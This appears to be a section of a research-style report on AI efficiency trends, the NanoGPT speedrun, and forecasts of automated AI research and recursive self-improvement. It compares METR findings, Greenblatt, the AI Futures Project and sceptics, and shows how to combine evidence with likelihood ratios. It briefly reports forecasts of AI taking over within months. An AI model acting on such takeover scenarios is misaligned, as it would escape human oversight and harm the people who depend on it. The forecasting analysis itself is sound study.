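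*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough example using GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips better and 8-fold from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about twofold a year. That is far slower than the densing law, although this rate is for cost rather than parameters.

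### Where small models still fall short

Small models are worst at recalling facts. Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, 82.5% to 78.1%, but scored only 64.0% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 scored 85.8%.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have apparently found ways to fit more reasoning into each parameter, but not more facts. An agent can look up many facts, but it may not know that a relevant result exists.

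Small models can also struggle with long texts. Phi-3.5-mini, a later model of the same size as Phi-3-mini, scored 94.3% on a test of using information from a text when the text was 4,000 tokens long, but 63.6% when it was 128,000. Size may not be the cause, because a 42-billion-parameter model from the same family declined almost as much. Microsoft suspects that the training data contained too few good long texts.

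A slightly higher error rate can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent cannot recover from an error. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets 97% right finishes 5% of the time. Real agents can fix some of their errors, but two models with nearly equal scores on short questions may still differ greatly on a research project.

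Small models also seem weaker on unfamiliar tasks, since open-weight models have a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models match or exceed the human baseline on MMLU, so scores on that benchmark now show little of this weakness.

### What cheaper capability implies about automated research

Small models were catching up quickly before agents could do much research. Phi-3-mini appeared in April 2024, and the densing law fits models going back to early 2023, so the rapid pace is not evidence that AI has automated research. A steeper trend after agents took over more of the work would be better evidence, though still not conclusive. Xiao and colleagues found that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when agents could not have been the cause. More money and more researchers are more likely explanations.

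There is little sign of a steeper trend in 2026. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, publishes an efficiency index that divides models' benchmark scores by the resources they use. The index rose by 362% in 2025 and by 105% in 2026, up to October. But the 2025 figure comes from a set of advanced benchmarks, and on the standard set its scores rose by only 48% that year. The index is too sensitive to the choice of tests to reveal a modest acceleration. The Muse Spark result, a more than tenfold saving in about a year, is also within the range of earlier estimates.

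In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one gaming graphics card in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so this forecast implies a longer lag than Epoch AI measured in 2025.

BestHub cites METR's finding that time horizons double about every 89 days as confirmation of the densing law, because the two rates are similar. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the densing law describes how small a model can be at a fixed level of performance, while time horizons track the best models of any size.

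Models that need less computation could still speed up research by letting a company run more AI researchers. If a company has enough chips to run 1,000 agents, and a year later a new model does equally good work with a tenth of the computation per token, the same chips could run 10,000 agents. In economic models of self-improvement, better software increases the supply of labour in this way.

The real increase would probably be smaller. Scher compared two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart and found that the newer one did better with about a tenth of the training computation. But the newer model cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. If the small model in the example needed three times as many tokens, the company could run about 3,300 agents instead of 10,000. Those agents would be only as good as last year's, and their experiments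 would also need chips.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. There is a public record of who found each improvement. A METR study covers 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

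METR's researcher, with help from Claude Code, rated each contribution's originality and traced the source of the idea. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the full speedup. Shallow and moderate contributions accounted for a factor of about 21, leaving about 1.5 for deeper ones. One record came mainly from switching to a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster.

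Only one of the competition's first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The first new idea was the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used in far larger models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each time alongside a person. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate in depth, and none introduced a new idea. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Recent human contributions were similar in depth, and four records are too few to show that agents have worse ideas than people. The list of records also omits failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how closely people directed the agents.

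The speedrun probably overstates the progress that matters for frontier models. The model has only 124 million parameters, so some of the improvements may not work at a larger scale. Two analyses that METR cites estimate that the number of operations needed to match the original GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. Training time can fall much faster because programmers also learn to use the chips better.

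The NanoGPT speedrun record stood near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it had fallen by a further 39%. Faster progress coincided with better agents, but agents are credited in only four official records, and contributors may not have reported all their use of AI. METR later counted only five credited AI contributions, as of August.

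Prime Intellect, an AI company, has since let agents work on the speedrun autonomously for about 10,000 training runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to find new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus repeatedly stopped working, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same settings.

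Cost is another way to compare agents with people. In its July note, METR estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement takes $2,500 of human labour. It proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agent. Many cheap agents would add little to research if they all stopped improving below that budget. If the horizon rose from a few thousand dollars to millions, agents could sustain the long searches that have so far depended on people.

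## How forecasters weigh the signals

In 2025, at least one prominent forecaster concluded from disappointing models that automated AI research was further off. In 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because coding agents had improved and, in November, because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The progress of small models and parity between developers had almost no influence on any of these forecasters.

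### Longer forecasts after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI R&D by the start of 2029. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered this to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Greenblatt was reacting to the lack of a large jump, not to a late release. Much bigger reinforcement learning runs could have raised METR's time horizon to eight hours by then, but they hadn't. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with a long-run average of about 210, which was fast but not extraordinary. Greenblatt thought that full automation by 2029 would probably require agents that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. For that, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which Greenblatt thought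 was about 25% likely.

A commenter objected that GPT-5 might be a poor guide to the state of OpenAI's research. For commercial reasons, the company may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model it could, while it kept developing better ones.

Five months later, METR revised its doubling time to 89 days, a slightly faster pace than the one Greenblatt had considered unlikely, although METR's figure was for 50% reliability rather than 80%.

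### Shorter forecasts in 2026

In the spring, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 back to about 26%, almost exactly where it had been at the start of 2025. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on easily checked software tasks reports the new estimate. Three Anthropic and OpenAI models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt had also expected a 4-fold gap between the time horizon on easily checked tasks and the one on METR's suite, but the gap was 20-fold.

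Forecasts depend somewhat on how automation is defined. Full automation means that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. Greenblatt gave a slightly higher probability, 30%, to a weaker milestone, at which a company would lose less by firing them than by going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt calls this "AI R&D parity", which is unrelated to parity between developers, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by early 2031. Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a similar milestone a 50% chance by early 2030.

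Greenblatt's estimate for 2028 stayed below 50% mainly because AI judgement was improving much more slowly than other agent skills. Matching top experts at getting results from expensive experiments seemed at least several years away. Claude Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal in October only partly contradicts this, because those tasks were short and had a clear score.

Cotra's short-range forecasts went out of date even faster. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

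In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark expects AI to become capable of building its own successor without human help before 2029, and puts the probability at 60% or more. That is more than twice Greenblatt's forecast for a similar milestone. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark gives a 30% chance for 2027. He expects the first demonstration to involve a model well below the frontier, since frontier models cost far more and take the work of many people.

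Clark's argument relies on public benchmarks, which show that AI can do most of the engineering. Clark extrapolates from engineering to research, expecting models to become creative enough to replace human researchers if scaling continues to work. Clark mentions one piece of weak evidence against this. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move, and ten years later nothing more impressive had replaced it as an example of machine insight. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 have weakened that objection.

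### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts several times a year, which makes it easy to see what changed its members' minds. Until the autumn it focused on the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

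Both forecasters had concluded that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

In August the AI Futures Project added a method that uses coding uplift. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

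months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Uplift would then reach the required level in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, that would happen about a year later. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would happen in late 2027.

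Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland saw some results from the uplift method before choosing its inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached similar dates.

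### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts far more than anything earlier in the year. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

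METR's central estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Lifland and colleagues started from that figure and used several methods to estimate when the milestone would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
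| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations in the full model that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because they then include slower growth. The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late.

However, all five rely heavily on evidence about one company. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. That speed-up now seems to have happened, so either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, although they could not determine which part failed. But if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times its earlier rate, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2,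 and there would be much less reason to change the forecast.

Others revised their views after the same assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

FutureSearch, which publishes probability estimates, was more cautious in October, giving a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. This is a different question from whether any developer automates its research, because DeepMind would have to both reach the threshold and acknowledge it.

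### The sceptical reply

Karthik Tadepalli, who built one of the economic models of self-improvement, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks after the November revision, he argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were changing their minds too quickly.

Tadepalli's first objection concerns what happens after AI has automated AI research. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They model this as one more milestone of AI research. Many people with longer forecasts expect other obstacles, such as the time needed to collect data in fields outside AI. METR studied only Anthropic's AI research, so its assessment gives those people no reason to change their minds.

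The second objection applies to automated research itself. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause.

Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of how much of the doubling extra experiments could explain. If larger training runs supply a third of normal progress, doubling the overall pace through experiments alone would take nearly eight times as many chips for experiments as the earlier trend would have provided. METR attributes about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, and extra experiments could account for that fifth with about 1.8 times as many chips as the trend. They could therefore easily explain part of the doubling, but explaining all of it would take an enormous increase in chips. Outsiders would need Anthropic's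 figures to settle the matter.

### Why parity and small models counted for so little

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which the leading company's advantage grows as its best models speed up its own research. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the leading companies are close together, and predicts that they will stay close because researchers change employers and take ideas with them. Under the scenario's assumptions, continued parity should count as some evidence against a strong feedback loop.

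None of the AI Futures Project's three forecasting methods from August includes the gap between developers. The forecasters considered the Chinese lag only when they checked *AI 2027* against events, since the scenario had predicted a lag of about six months. One copy of the August post puts the actual lag at 7 months and another, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it at 4, but the difference did not affect the forecast dates.

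Greenblatt and Clark gave no weight to parity between developers either, and none of these forecasters treated small models catching up with larger ones as a sign of automation. This seems reasonable, because developers copy each other's methods and small models were already improving quickly before agents could do much research.

Deliberate delays also have no effect on the AI Futures Project's dates. Since August, its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a safety pause would postpone the actual event without making the forecast wrong.

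### The same data, different conclusions

Forecasters can agree about every measurement and still disagree about where it leads. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind:

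- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon disappear.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some tasks completely, and progress then depends on the tasks it cannot do.
- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

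The early evidence could look the same in all four cases. If AI does a growing share of a company's research, a forecaster who expects an explosion will see the start of a feedback loop. One who expects Amdahl's law to dominate may reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Failures are just as ambiguous. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while others blamed the software that connected the models to the computer and expected rapid improvement once somebody fixed it. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the disagreement in advance, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect early or to rule out.

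Interviews from August and September 2025 found a similar division. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies and nine at universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

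The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. They also see models before the public does, so they may have better evidence. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which gain from optimistic predictions. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one interviewee said that anyone at a university who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

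The interviews are more useful for explaining the disagreement than for measuring it. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, the sample was not random, and an AI system, Claude, sorted the answers into the categories that show the split. The interviews also took place before the agents of 2026 existed. One interviewee suggested a tenfold uplift for researchers as a milestone, and a year later Anthropic's informal staff polls averaged about twelvefold. People still disagree about how close automation is, partly because nobody had specified how to measure the uplift.

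### How accurate earlier forecasts were

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for the main events, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found progress about one month behind the scenario, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario was less than six months old, so a one-month delay meant that progress was at roughly 80% of the predicted pace.

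In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February, then at about 75% after more data came in. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but the best score on a version of SWE-bench in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

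The overall figure depends on how one averages the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's figure from 65% to 75%. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the original forecast, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected version.

Uplift, the measure closest to automated research, was well behind the *AI 2027* scenario in both February and August. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Agents improved that autumn, but most of the reversal came from replacing the forecasters' own estimate with one derived from METR's assessment. If new evidence can change the result this much, the scenario's record on automation is still very uncertain.

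In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that most forecasters had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they predicted within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

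Todd's forecasts were also too low. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume benchmark progress will soon slow down. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of full automation, which nobody can score yet. A forecaster could have badly underestimated benchmark progress and still be right that the last few research tasks will take years to automate. Company leaders' predictions will also be tested soon. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expects events to have clearly disproved Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027.

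### Combining the signals

Likelihood ratios provide a way to combine strong and weak evidence. For each signal, a forecaster estimates how probable it would be if a claim were true and how probable if it were false, then divides the first number by the second. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. The calculation is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

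Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at a particular company. Before looking at the evidence, the forecaster puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. All the numbers below are invented.

| Signal | Probability if AI has doubled the pace | Probability if it has not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals have equally capable models | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
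| The company's new model is late | 45% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Small models match older large ones | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Outside evaluators with inside access report a doubling due to AI | 60% | 15% | 4 |

The three indirect signals lower the odds from 0.25 to about 0.17, or a probability of 14%. The inside assessment then raises them:

0.25 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 1 × 4 = 0.675

Odds of 0.675 to 1 are a probability of about 40%.

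The calculation also helps find the source of a disagreement. If another forecaster thinks rivals can copy everything within weeks, parity gets a ratio of 1 and the answer rises to 47%. If a third has less confidence in the inside assessment and gives it a ratio of 2, the answer falls to 25%. In this example, discussing the assessment would be more useful than arguing about parity.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the signals are independent, given whether the claim is true. Suppose the forecaster also counts a staff poll, with a ratio of 2, and a newly revised forecast of automated research, with a ratio of 3. Together they raise the probability from 40% to 80%. But if the evaluators had already considered the poll, and the forecast changed because of their assessment, the forecaster has counted much of the same evidence three times. The AI Futures Project's November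 forecast is largely a consequence of METR's assessment, so it should add little confidence for anyone who has already counted that assessment.

Indirect signals can overlap too. If a company holds back its best model for safety testing, its rivals have time to catch up, so the delay partly explains the parity. Forecasters should therefore take the earlier signals into account when they choose each new ratio. If accounting for the delay changed the ratio for parity from 0.75 to 0.9, the final probability would be about 45% instead of 40%.
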